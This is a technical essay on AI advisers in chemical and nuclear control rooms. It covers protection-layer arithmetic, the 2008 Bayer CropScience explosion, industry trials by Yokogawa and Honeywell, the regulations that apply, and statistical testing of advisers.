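Write access, which is permission to change settings, is the most dangerous thing to share. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) explains that control and safety systems are no longer independent once cyber-attacks are included in the analysis. If an adviser could write to both systems, an intruder or a software error could cause an upset and switch off the protection against it. An adviser only makes recommendations, so it does not need this access. A connection whose hardware can carry data in only one direction protects the plant better than a setting that someone can change.

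### Can an adviser earn credit?

An adviser can't be a protection layer by itself, because it doesn't act on the plant. The British guidance covers a similar case, software that helps operators track tank filling. It says these aids may contribute to the reliability claimed for the operator but are not a separate layer, partly because they rely on the same person to stop the transfer. It also tells analysts to check whether operators have come to depend on the aid to know when to act.

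A plant may not be able to claim even that modest credit. If the alarm comes through the ordinary control system, the lowest failure probability allowed in the analysis is 0.1, even if the plant has measured an improvement to 0.05. This limit is a sensible precaution, though it seems too strict if the improvement is real. A plant would need a great many upsets to tell 0.05 from 0.1, and still more to find out how often the adviser and the operator fail together.

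Too much credit could also leave the plant with a weaker trip, because engineers normally specify the safety instrumented system last, to provide the risk reduction that the other layers don't. Suppose the target is 0.0001 accidents a year and the analysts decide that an operator with an adviser fails only one time in a hundred. The safety system then needs a PFD of only 0.1. If the operator really fails one time in ten, the plant will have 0.001 accidents a year, ten times the target. The weaker trip will remain even if the plant later removes the adviser.

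Using the adviser to check the operator's decisions doesn't avoid the problem. According to the guidance, a checker who uses the same information as the first person will make the same error, and people may take less care when they expect someone to check their work. An adviser could be useful if it checks a valve setting against an independent flow reading, but it adds much less if it repeats the diagnosis from readings the operator has already seen.

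### Does a reliable trip make over-reliance acceptable?

Over-reliance matters even when there is a trip to catch mistakes. In the example, an operator who accepted false reassurance in every upset would raise the accident rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 a year. The trip would be no less reliable, but the plant would need it once every ten years instead of once every hundred. The safety system would have to be ten times as reliable to restore the original accident rate.

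Trips also have drawbacks. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a process safety conference paper, cites people's ability to recognise false alarms and avoid unnecessary shutdowns as one reason human response is valuable. After a shutdown the plant has to start up again, which can be dangerous, as in the Texas City explosion.

A good automatic trip makes some over-reliance on the adviser tolerable. If the worst result of bad advice is that a well-tested trip stops a pump, the plant loses some production and staff learn about a fault in the adviser. For this to hold at the methanol tank, the trip would have to act before air gets in and work without the adviser's pressure sensor.

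Automatic trips do not protect against every hazard. No trip could have stopped the outside operators at Toledo from draining naphtha onto the ground. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after it trips, and at Three Mile Island the crew cut back the emergency water that was removing it. Some dangers develop in a quantity that no instrument measures, such as a chemical concentration that only a laboratory can test. If the operator in the example were the last layer of protection, the plant could expect one accident in 100 years without the adviser and one in about 42 years with the misled adviser.

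A trip also gives no protection while somebody has bypassed it. Suppose a safety function has a PFD of 0.01 but operators bypass it 10 per cent of the time. Its average PFD is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.11, which is 11 times the figure assumed in the analysis. The real figure may be worse, because people tend to bypass safety functions during start-ups, when upsets are more likely.

### The Bayer CropScience explosion

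On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two operators. Authorities advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) traces the accident to departures from the written start-up procedure, including bypassing safety devices.

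The vessel, called the residue treater, broke down leftover insecticide (methomyl) in waste solvent so the plant could burn the solvent as fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, and decomposes faster as it gets hotter. The procedure therefore had operators fill the treater about 30 per cent full with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135 °C before adding any waste. The hot solvent diluted the methomyl and broke it down as it arrived, so it could not build up.

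Interlocks enforced part of this sequence. An interlock automatically blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a set condition is met. The interlocks kept the waste valve shut until the treater was hot enough and the liquid was circulating.

But several operators told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C. To start the unit, some of them bypassed the temperature interlock and opened the waste valve by hand, letting heat from the methomyl supply the last few degrees. This worked whenever the treater already held plenty of hot solvent. Managers knew about it, according to the board's news release, *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011).

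In 2008 the plant installed a new control system with different screens and, for some readings, different units. The operators worked from an unapproved draft procedure that lacked operating details for the new system. The full document was more than 1,000 pages long, and many operators said they did not rely on it. In the safety review before the restart, someone had nevertheless ticked "yes" to the question of whether adequate procedures existed.

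Bypassing an interlock was supposed to require a password that the operators didn't have. But during the start-up, a supervisor's login had been left open, so anyone could bypass one. The programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator began feeding waste into the treater, which was nearly empty because nobody had put in the clean solvent. The night shift did not tell the day shift. Equipment faults earlier in the process had left far too much methomyl dissolved in the waste. The staff did not review the laboratory results that showed this. They had found no methomyl crystals in the centrifuges and concluded that the unit wasn't making any.

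That evening the temperature in the treater began to rise, much as the operator expected during heating. The control system showed steam flowing to the heater, but the steam valve was shut and the methomyl was heating itself. The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10.25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent, turned the cooling up fully and sent two colleagues to look. The treater exploded at 10.33 p.m. and killed them both.

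The procedure was out of date, but even the draft included the steps that would have prevented the explosion. The more basic problem was that both the procedure and the interlock required a temperature that the equipment apparently could not reach. Operators had to depart from the procedure and bypass the interlock to start the unit, and after doing so safely a few times, they no longer took either very seriously. The problem should have gone through management of change, the formal review a plant must make before altering equipment, software or procedures. That review could have led to a better heater or a properly studied reduction in the required temperature.

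The hazard analysis obscured the problem because the treater's layers of protection were not independent, and each was adequate only if others worked. In 2005, Bayer's analysts assumed that operators followed the procedure and that the interlocks were always active, and concluded that the treater needed no further protection. Its pressure relief design also relied on working interlocks to keep the methomyl concentration low. The CSB recommended that Bayer's hazard studies specifically examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards, and *Status Change Summary* (2017) records that the CSB later accepted the company's response.

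An adviser might have made little difference. One trained on earlier start-ups would have learned that operators normally open the valve at 130 °C with the interlock bypassed. The false steam reading and the rising temperature would both have suggested normal heating. But an adviser with access to the laboratory results and the list of active bypasses could have warned in the morning that concentrated waste was entering an almost empty vessel. By the time the alarm sounded, the cooling system could no longer stop the reaction, and the only useful advice would have been to keep people away.

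The pattern at Bayer also appeared at Kuraray America, where the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2022) listed disabled interlocks, operating procedures and the response to alarms among the safety issues in its investigation.

### Automated procedures

A plant can make steps harder to skip by having the control system carry them out. The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-106, *Procedure Automation for Continuous Process Operations* (2023), sets out models and a life cycle for doing this in start-ups, shutdowns, abnormal situations, holds and changes of feed or product. It covers how automated procedures interact with manual ones, but not the manual procedures themselves. One reason for the work, according to *Report on Capturing Knowledge in Continuous Process Automation Released*, is that plants are particularly vulnerable when inexperienced operators carry out unfamiliar tasks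 by hand during start-ups and shutdowns.

An automated version of the PAL01 procedure could set the nitrogen flow, time the two-minute watch, start the backup supply and keep the pump above its 0.5 kW minimum. ISA recommends automating functions that are well defined and deterministic, which frees operators to handle exceptions and unexpected problems. Automating the procedure doesn't need AI, and engineers can test the whole sequence in advance.

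At Bayer, an automated start-up could have kept the waste valve closed until the treater held enough solvent. It would also have stopped at the step requiring 130 °C, because that temperature was never reached. Staff would then have had to solve the heater problem, or someone would have found a way to force the sequence past that step.

Automated steps can also be wrong. An undocumented change in Bayer's new control system shut the flow to both the heater and the cooler when the treater switched from heating to cooling. Investigators concluded that the change did not cause the explosion, but a thorough test should have found it.

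An automated procedure usually runs on the ordinary control system, so the control failure that starts an upset may also disable it. Analysts therefore can't simply count the procedure as another layer of protection.

Automated procedures combine well with an AI adviser. The adviser could recommend a tested sequence, the operator could approve it, and the control system could check the starting conditions before carrying it out. Bad advice could still start the wrong sequence, but it could not add or remove steps.

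### When the advice would require a bypass

An AI adviser may calculate that the best action is one that an interlock blocks. It should not recommend bypassing the interlock, because its model may omit the hazard that the interlock is meant to prevent, and a single faulty reading could have caused both the advice and the apparent need for a bypass.

When an interlock blocks an action, the adviser could display the condition responsible, such as "waste valve locked: treater at 130 °C, minimum 135 °C". If it hid the conflict, the operator might find a workaround without knowing the danger. The adviser could then offer only approved choices, such as holding the start-up, checking the heater or shutting down, and report the problem to the engineers responsible for the interlock. If the same interlock blocked several start-ups, those reports would give the engineers a reason to review the equipment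 and the limit.

Some bypasses are legitimate. Technicians may need one to test a sensor, or a failed sensor may cause an interlock to block a necessary action. Someone with the authority to approve a bypass should then make the decision. That person can check other instruments, set a time limit and arrange temporary protection. The adviser can supply readings, but its confidence in the action should not count as evidence that the bypass is safe.

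Once a bypass is in place, the adviser's other recommendations may no longer be sound, because a setting that was acceptable with a working trip may be too risky without one. The adviser should therefore receive the list of active bypasses, keep it displayed to the operator, including across shift changes, and withdraw any advice that assumes the bypassed protection is working.

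## Could AI replace written procedures?

An adviser that offers only approved choices still depends on people to write and approve them. Vimal Kapur, chief executive of Honeywell Technologies, which sells AI for control rooms, argues that people in refineries and elsewhere can no longer keep up with the exceptions, and that AI is the answer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*).

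The case for replacing written procedures altogether rests on four claims: procedure writers can't foresee every state of a plant, an AI adviser can calculate the right action from live data, operators lose time searching for the right document, and having two sources of instructions confuses them. Each claim is at least partly true, but most are better reasons to add an adviser than to withdraw the documents.

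### States that nobody foresaw

Suppose one section of a plant has a total of 20 pumps, valves and sensors, and each either works or has failed. That gives 2^20 combinations, or just over a million, which is too many for anyone to write a procedure for each.

Procedure writers don't need to anticipate every combination of faults, because many combinations call for the same response. The PAL01 procedure works for any fault that a manual nitrogen setting or the backup supply will fix, and a symptom-based nuclear procedure restores cooling regardless of what stopped it. But a response that suits most cases can do harm in one. The reactor trip procedure, for example, would have cut off the cooling that crews had just restored. An AI adviser that ran a simulation from the current readings could predict such harm even if nobody had considered that combination of faults.

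However, as with the shared nitrogen pipe, the simulation can combine only the equipment and faults that its designers included. The argument also gives no reason to withdraw the procedure for states that its writers foresaw.

### Calculating the right action

Plant readings leave out facts that can make an action wrong, such as a technician working on the backup nitrogen line. A written procedure doesn't contain this fact either, but it can include a step to check the line before using it. A plant could connect an AI adviser to its work permits and laboratory results, but the adviser would still need a similar step for anything the plant doesn't record.

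An adviser also has to be more accurate to replace a procedure than to supplement it, because it must do well in the ordinary upsets that the procedure already handles. Take the earlier invented figures, in which the procedure is right in 95 per cent of the states it was written for and 60 per cent of the others, and one upset in ten is unforeseen. The table shows how many of 1,000 upsets each source would get right on its own:

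| | Procedure | Adviser that is right 90% of the time | Adviser that is right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen upsets (900) | 855 | 810 | 873 |
| Unforeseen upsets (100) | 60 | 90 | 97 |
| Total | 915 | 900 | 970 |

The 90 per cent adviser would be a poor replacement unless more than one in seven upsets were unforeseen. The 97 per cent adviser is better than the procedure in both foreseen and unforeseen upsets, so the case for replacement is most persuasive there.

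Even then, the procedure has some value as a second opinion. If the procedure and the better adviser make mistakes independently, the procedure is right in about 27 of the 30 upsets that the adviser gets wrong. But it is also wrong in about 82 upsets that the adviser gets right. Keeping it therefore improves the total only if operators are at least three times as likely to switch to the procedure when the adviser is wrong as when the adviser is right. They might manage that in the methanol tank, where they would soon see that the pressure wasn't recovering after wrong advice. Without such feedback, they might not, and the plant would do better on average if they followed the adviser. However, the average doesn't reflect how bad each mistake is, and nobody has shown that a real adviser is right 97 per cent of the time in a real plant.

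### Searching, and following two sets of instructions

A plant can make a procedure quicker to find without withdrawing it, for instance by having the alarm open the document. Supporters of replacement can reply that this doesn't help an operator who has 55 new alarms and doesn't know which one matters, and that reading and troubleshooting take time even with the right page open. Both points are good, but an AI adviser can work alongside the written procedures, picking out the right one and marking the steps that the readings already settle. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants with the adviser saved time while the full procedures were still on the screen.

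Participants who tried to follow both the procedure and the AI adviser at once did worse, partly because the two duplicated information. A single merged display could remove the duplication, but real disagreements would remain and would still take time to settle. Withdrawing the procedure would save that time by hiding the disagreements, and the adviser would still be wrong in the same cases. No group used the adviser alone, so it is unknown whether the confused participants would have done better that way.

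### The document's other jobs

A written procedure helps operators choose the next action, but it also gives the crew a shared plan, records the hazard analysis, supports training, sets a standard for judging what people did, and remains usable when the computers fail.

An AI adviser could show everyone the same plan and keep it more up to date than a booklet. But the plan may change while people are carrying it out. Suppose a field operator goes to open a valve on the backup nitrogen line, and the adviser then changes the plan because the main supply appears to have recovered. The control-room operator sees the new plan while the field operator is still following the old one. To avoid this, the adviser would have to show the whole sequence in numbered steps, keep it fixed until a stated condition is met, and make the operator confirm each change with the rest of the crew.

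The record of hazard analysis in a procedure is harder to reproduce. The formaldehyde adviser's influence diagram contains limits and costs but not the reasons for them, and nobody can extract those reasons from its neural network. Engineers would have to write much of a procedure in another format, attaching an explanation and a source to every limit, such as why the methanol pump must not go below 0.5 kW, and listing the actions that the adviser must never recommend.

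An adviser has some advantages for training. Instructors could use it to produce worked examples for hundreds of simulated upsets, far more than any set of documents covers. Staff at one Japanese chemical plant say they have learned new techniques by watching an AI system move two valves in ways that people would not have thought of. But trainees also need something stable to learn before an upset begins. If retraining the adviser changes the response it recommends, operators will keep practising the old one until somebody tells them. They would need a fixed set of basic responses, and a briefing whenever the advice on a familiar upset changes.

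An AI adviser could keep a better record than a paper procedure does, including the readings, the advice, the software version and the operator's response. That record would help an investigator establish what happened, but not whether the operator acted correctly. If the advice were the only standard, any operator who followed it would have acted correctly, even if a tank collapsed. The plant would still need limits approved in advance and a named person responsible for each version of the adviser.

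An AI adviser can't be the backup for its own failure. A second copy on separate hardware would help if the first crashed, but not if bad data or an attack affected both. If a control room has ten upsets a year and the adviser is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, the crew will face an upset without it about once in ten years. This will happen more often if the same power failure can cause an upset and stop the adviser. When it does happen, some operators may never have handled an upset unaided.

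The fallback could be much smaller than the present library, though. A plant might keep a few paper procedures for bringing each unit to a safe state, instead of one for each of 80 alarms. Some upsets that a fuller procedure could have corrected would then end in a shutdown, and the crews would have to practise those few procedures regularly.

### Procedures assembled for the present state

A middle option between a fixed document and unrestricted AI advice is software that assembles a procedure for the plant's current state from steps engineers have already approved. Each step must specify an action, the conditions under which it is allowed, its limits and the expected result. The software reads the plant's state and looks for a sequence that ends in a safe state, with each step allowed at the point where it occurs. It can test the sequence in a simulator before showing it to the operator.

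For the methanol tank, the library might contain three steps: set the nitrogen flow by hand, start the backup supply, and slow the pump to no less than 0.5 kW. If the main supply has failed, setting the flow by hand can't help. The written procedure is to start the backup next and slow the pump only if the pressure is still too low. Software might slow the pump first, because the tank then loses pressure more slowly during the two minutes the backup takes to start.

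That order seems sensible, but nobody has approved it. Slowing the pump cuts the methanol supply to the rest of the plant, and an engineer might have had a good reason to put that step last. Eight steps can go in 40,320 orders, so engineers can't review them one by one. They would have to approve rules about order, such as "never slow the pump before telling the reactor operator", and a missing rule would be as dangerous as a missing step.

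*Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes a system that generates more of the procedure. Its users supply knowledge about the plant, a scenario that leads to an undesirable state, and an objective function (a formula for scoring outcomes). The system combines this knowledge with a simulation and reinforcement learning to produce a procedure with exact control settings and an explanation of why it should work. Because the input is a scenario, engineers could run such a system months ahead and review the result like any other draft. Running it during an upset would cover states nobody had thought to try, but leave no time for that review.

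Honeywell's new AI control-room product, Experion Cognition, uses a small language model to turn a plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, according to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). If no procedure exists, the software prompts engineers to set out the logic. The plant's experts verify every case before operators can use it, and the system generates nothing new during an upset. This protects operators from invented steps, but the product can't offer them a new procedure for a state nobody foresaw, and that ability was the best argument for replacing written procedures.

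### Acting with the operator's consent

Software can also carry out the steps once the operator agrees. If operators approve each step separately, they can stop after any of them, but this takes time and they may start approving steps out of habit. Approving a whole sequence at once is faster, but operators may find it hard to follow what the plant is doing.

Requiring an operator's consent before an AI acts protects the plant only if the operator has some basis for refusing. In the Berlin life-support experiment, 14 people had an aid that carried out the repair once they agreed, and five of them accepted its wrong diagnosis. A consent button in a control room would probably do little better unless the screen also showed the evidence and the expected result.

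The approval an action needs could depend on how easily the operator can undo it. Raising the nitrogen flow slightly is easy to reverse, so the system might do it at once and tell the operator. Switching to the backup supply could require the operator's approval. Draining a vessel can't be reversed and should require a second person's approval too. Approval should also lapse if the readings change before the system acts, since the operator approved the action under different conditions.

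### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

For 35 days in early 2022, an AI system ran part of a chemical plant in Japan owned by the materials company JSR. The control-system maker Yokogawa had developed the AI with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa and JSR called the test a world first (Yokogawa, 2022).

The AI controlled a distillation column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had been adjusting two of the column's valves by hand because ordinary controllers could not keep the liquid level steady and make good use of waste heat when rain or snow changed the temperature.

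Yokogawa trained the system by reinforcement learning in a simulator built from the plant's design information. Staff then compared its choices with past operating data and live readings, and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with them. At this stage the system only recommended valve settings, which operators typed into the control system themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The companies then connected it directly to the valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February. During that time the plant made products good enough to ship, and people mostly monitored the process.

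The plant's existing interlocks and other safety functions stayed in force throughout. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and staff could stop it and return to normal control. Several operators phoned a colleague during the trial to ask whether they could stop it, because the valves were moving in ways they hadn't expected. A plant would be wise to settle in writing, before it starts, whether operators can stop the AI without asking, since an operator who has to ask permission may stop it too late to help.

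The system continued running for most of the following year, and the plant then formally adopted it. According to Yokogawa (2023), it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control had. Yokogawa also calls the system robust because the same AI model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But according to the plant's later account, a new, more stable version started up after that shutdown, in April 2022. Both may be true if the old model still worked and the companies improved it anyway, but then most of the year's results came from the new version.

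The AI took over a task that operators had performed by judgement, in a part of the plant that was already running. Yokogawa's accounts don't describe the AI starting up the column, shutting it down or handling an emergency, and they don't report that the plant withdrew any written procedure. The trial is good evidence that AI can control a difficult process for a long time within existing safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it can handle upsets.

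### Honeywell and Borouge

The petrochemical company Borouge aims for an AI-powered autonomous control room at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, and in August 2025 it announced a proof of concept with Yokogawa (Borouge, 2025). A separate project with Honeywell has produced more results.

In January 2026, Borouge announced it had completed the Honeywell proof of concept in a live production environment. The company said the results indicated that the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent, reduce downtime by 20 per cent and lower operating costs by up to 15 per cent. These are projections from a trial, and the statement doesn't include its length, the number of upsets or the baseline.

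In its June announcement of Experion Cognition, Honeywell spoke of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production" but called the work at Ruwais a proof of concept. Borouge had yet to assess whether to extend it to the rest of the site and to other plants. Honeywell planned to begin selling the product in the third quarter of 2026. Borouge also had to repair the complex after Iranian attacks, and had restored it by August, as MEED's *Borouge restores Ruwais complex after Iranian attacks* (2026) reports. By November it was aiming for $100 million in value from AI and digital projects by 2027, according to TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026), but this financial target does not show what the control room does.

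Neither company's announcement specifies which written procedures, operating limits and trips stayed in force at Ruwais, or which actions the system took without approval. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the trial replaced any procedures or only automated some of their steps.

Honeywell's Experion control system can guide operators through a response procedure or carry out approved actions itself, according to Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026). By default, the system has no access to the safety controller or its software. Its AI runs on separate hardware from the core controls, so Honeywell can update one without disturbing the other. This design suggests that a plant with these settings would keep its trips and much of the content of its procedures, though operators might seldom open the documents.

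When a sensor drifts, the system can automatically replace its reading with a calculated value. That could have helped at Buncefield, where the level gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in. But if the system wrongly rejects a good sensor, the controllers and the operator may both work from a false number. The display should therefore keep the original reading visible and clearly mark the calculated one.

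Other companies have tried parts of the product. According to Colin Hams, the Honeywell manager who presented it, Chevron has deployed the product's alarm guidance and seen faster and more consistent responses. TotalEnergies uses its predictive alerts, and ADNOC Gas tested the tools for finding sensor faults and unusual process behaviour. Control Global gives no figures for these results. All three uses are closer to advice than to a control room that runs itself, and Hams said the industry was in the very early stages of adopting AI.

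Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that two executives from suppliers of industrial AI software agreed at a trade show in June 2026 that AI would not replace process control systems or traditional engineering. They considered the Middle East the furthest along in adopting AI and North American companies more cautious, partly because earlier digital projects had disappointed them.

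### Nuclear emergencies

In the first moments of a nuclear plant emergency, automatic systems already trip the reactor and can start emergency cooling without waiting for operators. An autonomous emergency system would also have to diagnose the accident, choose a strategy and cool the plant down over several hours, which the crew does now. Kang and Lee's guidance system automates part of the response by selecting the early tasks from the emergency procedure, but operators still carry them out.

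Researchers have begun to apply reinforcement learning to calmer parts of nuclear operation. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents to control a simulated microreactor, a very small reactor intended to run with few staff. The agents turn drums that speed up or slow down the chain reaction, to keep it steady and spread power properly through the core. They train on a neural network that imitates a detailed physics simulation, so they can learn errors from either one. The work involved no real reactor, so there were no procedures or trips to keep or withdraw.

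*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) cites a 2022 paper on automating the heat-up of a nuclear plant. Heat-up is a planned operation that the crew can pause if something looks wrong. In an emergency, the reactor keeps producing heat after the trip, so waiting also has consequences.

Designers of an emergency agent would have to train it almost entirely on simulated accidents, since real ones are rare. They would also have to settle in advance the trade-offs that procedures now leave to crews, such as whether to inject emergency water early. An agent that only carried out approved emergency steps would leave the procedures in force and could hand over to the crew at a known step. An agent that replaced the procedures would sometimes select actions outside the plant's licence conditions, and US rules require a person to approve such actions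 beforehand.

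## What must be shown before an adviser is used in a plant?

Rules that predate AI advisers govern operating instructions at chemical plants, and some make it hard to withdraw written procedures. The rules are less specific about what evidence a plant needs before it adds an adviser, so the plant must decide much of this itself.

### Legal duties on procedures

The main American rule is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which dates from 1992. It covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic, reactive or flammable chemicals. The employer must write operating procedures for every phase from first start-up to emergency shutdown. These must include the operating limits, the consequences of going outside them, and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. Operators must have ready access to the procedures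 and refresher training at least every three years. The employer must certify each year that the procedures are current and accurate.

The regulation doesn't mention paper, so text on a screen could count as written. But an employer can't certify an instruction, or train operators in it, before the adviser has written it. A plant that withdrew its procedures and relied on unrestricted advice would therefore very probably break the rule. Software that assembles a procedure from approved steps has a better chance of complying, provided the employer certifies the whole library of steps, including the rules for their order, and operators can still open it when the adviser is down.

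OSHA also requires a hazard analysis that covers human factors and the consequences of controls failing, and a team must update it at least every five years. If operators will depend on an adviser, that team should examine what happens when the adviser gives wrong advice, gives no advice or is unavailable.

The European Union's counterpart is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical release in 1976 prompted the first such law. It requires companies to prevent major accidents through a safety management system. In Britain, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) imposes similar duties and requires the safety management system to include procedures and instructions for safe operation, alarm management and management of change.

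The looser European wording lists no phases and requires no annual certificate, so a company could more easily argue that an adviser's output is a form of instruction. However, EU sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must demonstrate in a safety report that their system is in effect. Such a site would have to convince inspectors that instructions nobody had seen in advance were safe, which is much harder than showing them a reviewed document.

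### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU AI Act puts its main duties for control-room software on "high-risk" systems. An adviser can become high-risk in two ways.

One way is through a list of uses, which includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production and oil refining are not on the list, so an adviser for the methanol tank would normally not be covered, however dangerous the tank is. An adviser at a nuclear power station could be covered because the station supplies electricity. An adviser at a chemical works that also heats a nearby town could be covered too, if it helps to run the heat supply.

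The other way is through product law, which covers AI built into products that need an outside safety assessment, such as some pressure equipment. An adviser that a plant adds to its own control room would rarely be part of such a product, although a manufacturer might sell one with a packaged unit.

Either way, the adviser usually has to be a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the definition in July 2026 to cover components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

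The provider determines the intended purpose, so a vendor could describe an adviser as an efficiency tool. The part of the definition about failure limits this, but it is difficult to apply to software that only advises. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classifies similar systems differently. It lists AI that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data to support decisions about shutdown procedures as in scope, but AI that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can act as out of scope.

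The European Commission reasons that such a warning is one precaution among several, that the grid doesn't depend on it, and that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings. It also doesn't apply to an adviser's recommendations, because a wrong recommendation can start a process upset.

By the same reasoning, an adviser's legal status could depend on whether it supplements or replaces written procedures. A power station that keeps its full procedures can run without the adviser, so the adviser looks like an optional precaution. If the station has withdrawn the procedures, the crew depends on the adviser in an upset, and a failure of the adviser would more clearly endanger people.

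A system on the list can still avoid high-risk status if it performs only a preparatory task. But according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a system that produces a specific recommendation can't count as preparatory. On that reading, an adviser that recommends a nitrogen flow of 5.6 m³/h would not qualify for the exception. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

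Under Article 14 of the Act, the designers of a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, particularly when it gives recommendations. Those people must also be able to disregard its output or stop it. The Berlin experiments suggest that practice with a failing adviser would meet the first requirement much better than a warning on the screen.

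Under the July amendment, Article 14 will not apply to high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to install advisers early and, unfortunately, to avoid redesigning them. Technical standards are also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covers quality management.

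Seveso still applies to an adviser outside the high-risk category. The company using it must also take measures to help its staff understand AI, although the amended Act doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

### Regulators and technical standards

Nuclear regulators can ask for evidence before a plant makes a change. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a US plant that wants to alter equipment or procedures described in its safety analysis must first work out whether it needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval. Replacing an emergency procedure with an adviser would very likely require approval, but adding an adviser that only displays extra information might not.

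The commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of autonomy, from AI that assists human decisions to AI that decides with no human involvement. In a joint paper published in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators considered autonomy together with the consequences of failure. Under that approach, an adviser on emergency water injection needs much stronger evidence than an adviser on pump maintenance schedules, even though both only advise.

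Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies its existing law to AI. It expects companies to assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to put controls in place that reduce those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A company can therefore choose its own tests, but it is responsible for defending them after an accident.

The process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, IEC 61511, barely covers an adviser that stays completely separate from those systems. It becomes relevant if the two share equipment or if the plant claims that the adviser reduces risk. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software above the lowest of its four integrity levels. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that AI outside a safety function can still affect it indirectly, for example when an adviser causes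 extra upsets that make the trip operate more often. The report describes methods but sets no requirements. A follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They also want people to oversee the AI and the plant to be able to run safely when the AI fails. An adviser seems to follow the advice on safety decisions because it leaves the decision to the operator, but whether it does in practice depends on how often operators reject bad advice, which a plant can measure.

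### Replaying upsets and running silently

The cheapest test is to feed the adviser recorded data from past upsets and note what it would have displayed, and when. Engineers usually know the cause by then, so they can mark each diagnosis right or wrong. They should leave out any upset they used to build or tune the adviser, and supply only the information that the control room had at the time. If a laboratory result reached the database at noon, they must not give it to the adviser at an earlier point in the test.

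The events in a recording don't change in response to advice. Suppose that in the second minute the adviser recommends switching to the backup nitrogen supply, but the crew in the recording didn't switch until the fifth. From the second minute on, the recorded pressure shows only what happened without the advice. Engineers would need a simulator to find out what would have happened if the crew had followed it.

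The adviser can next run on live data with its screen hidden from the crew. This exposes problems that recordings often miss, such as a data feed that freezes or a model that flags cold weather as a fault. It is also the best way to count false warnings. A month without one is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of up to about three a month. The plant needs a rule that engineers who see a credible warning from the hidden adviser tell the crew, and then stop treating that upset as a comparison between the adviser and an unaided crew.

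Neither test involves an operator using the advice. Both can eliminate a poor adviser quickly, but neither can show that a good one helps.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the adviser has a chance p of being wrong in each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record 5 per cent of the time:

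(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

So 300 clean tests support a claim that the adviser is wrong no more than 1 per cent of the time. A single failure raises the number of tests needed by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | About 30 | About 47 |
| Above 5% | About 60 | About 95 |
| Above 1% | About 300 | About 475 |
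| Above 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,750 |

A control room with ten upsets a year would take 30 years to collect 300, so most of the tests have to come from a simulator. The tests need to cover different faults, operating states and sensor failures, in roughly the proportions the plant expects. Simulating the failed pressure controller 300 times, with a slightly different starting pressure each time, would show little more than simulating it once.

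Even a well-mixed test set can contain too few tests of one kind of failure to reveal a weakness. If 15 of the 300 tests involve a stuck sensor and the adviser passes them all, the results rule out only a failure rate above about 18 per cent for stuck sensors. That rate may matter most, because a stuck sensor can mislead the adviser and the operator at the same time. A plant should therefore set a separate target for each dangerous kind of failure.

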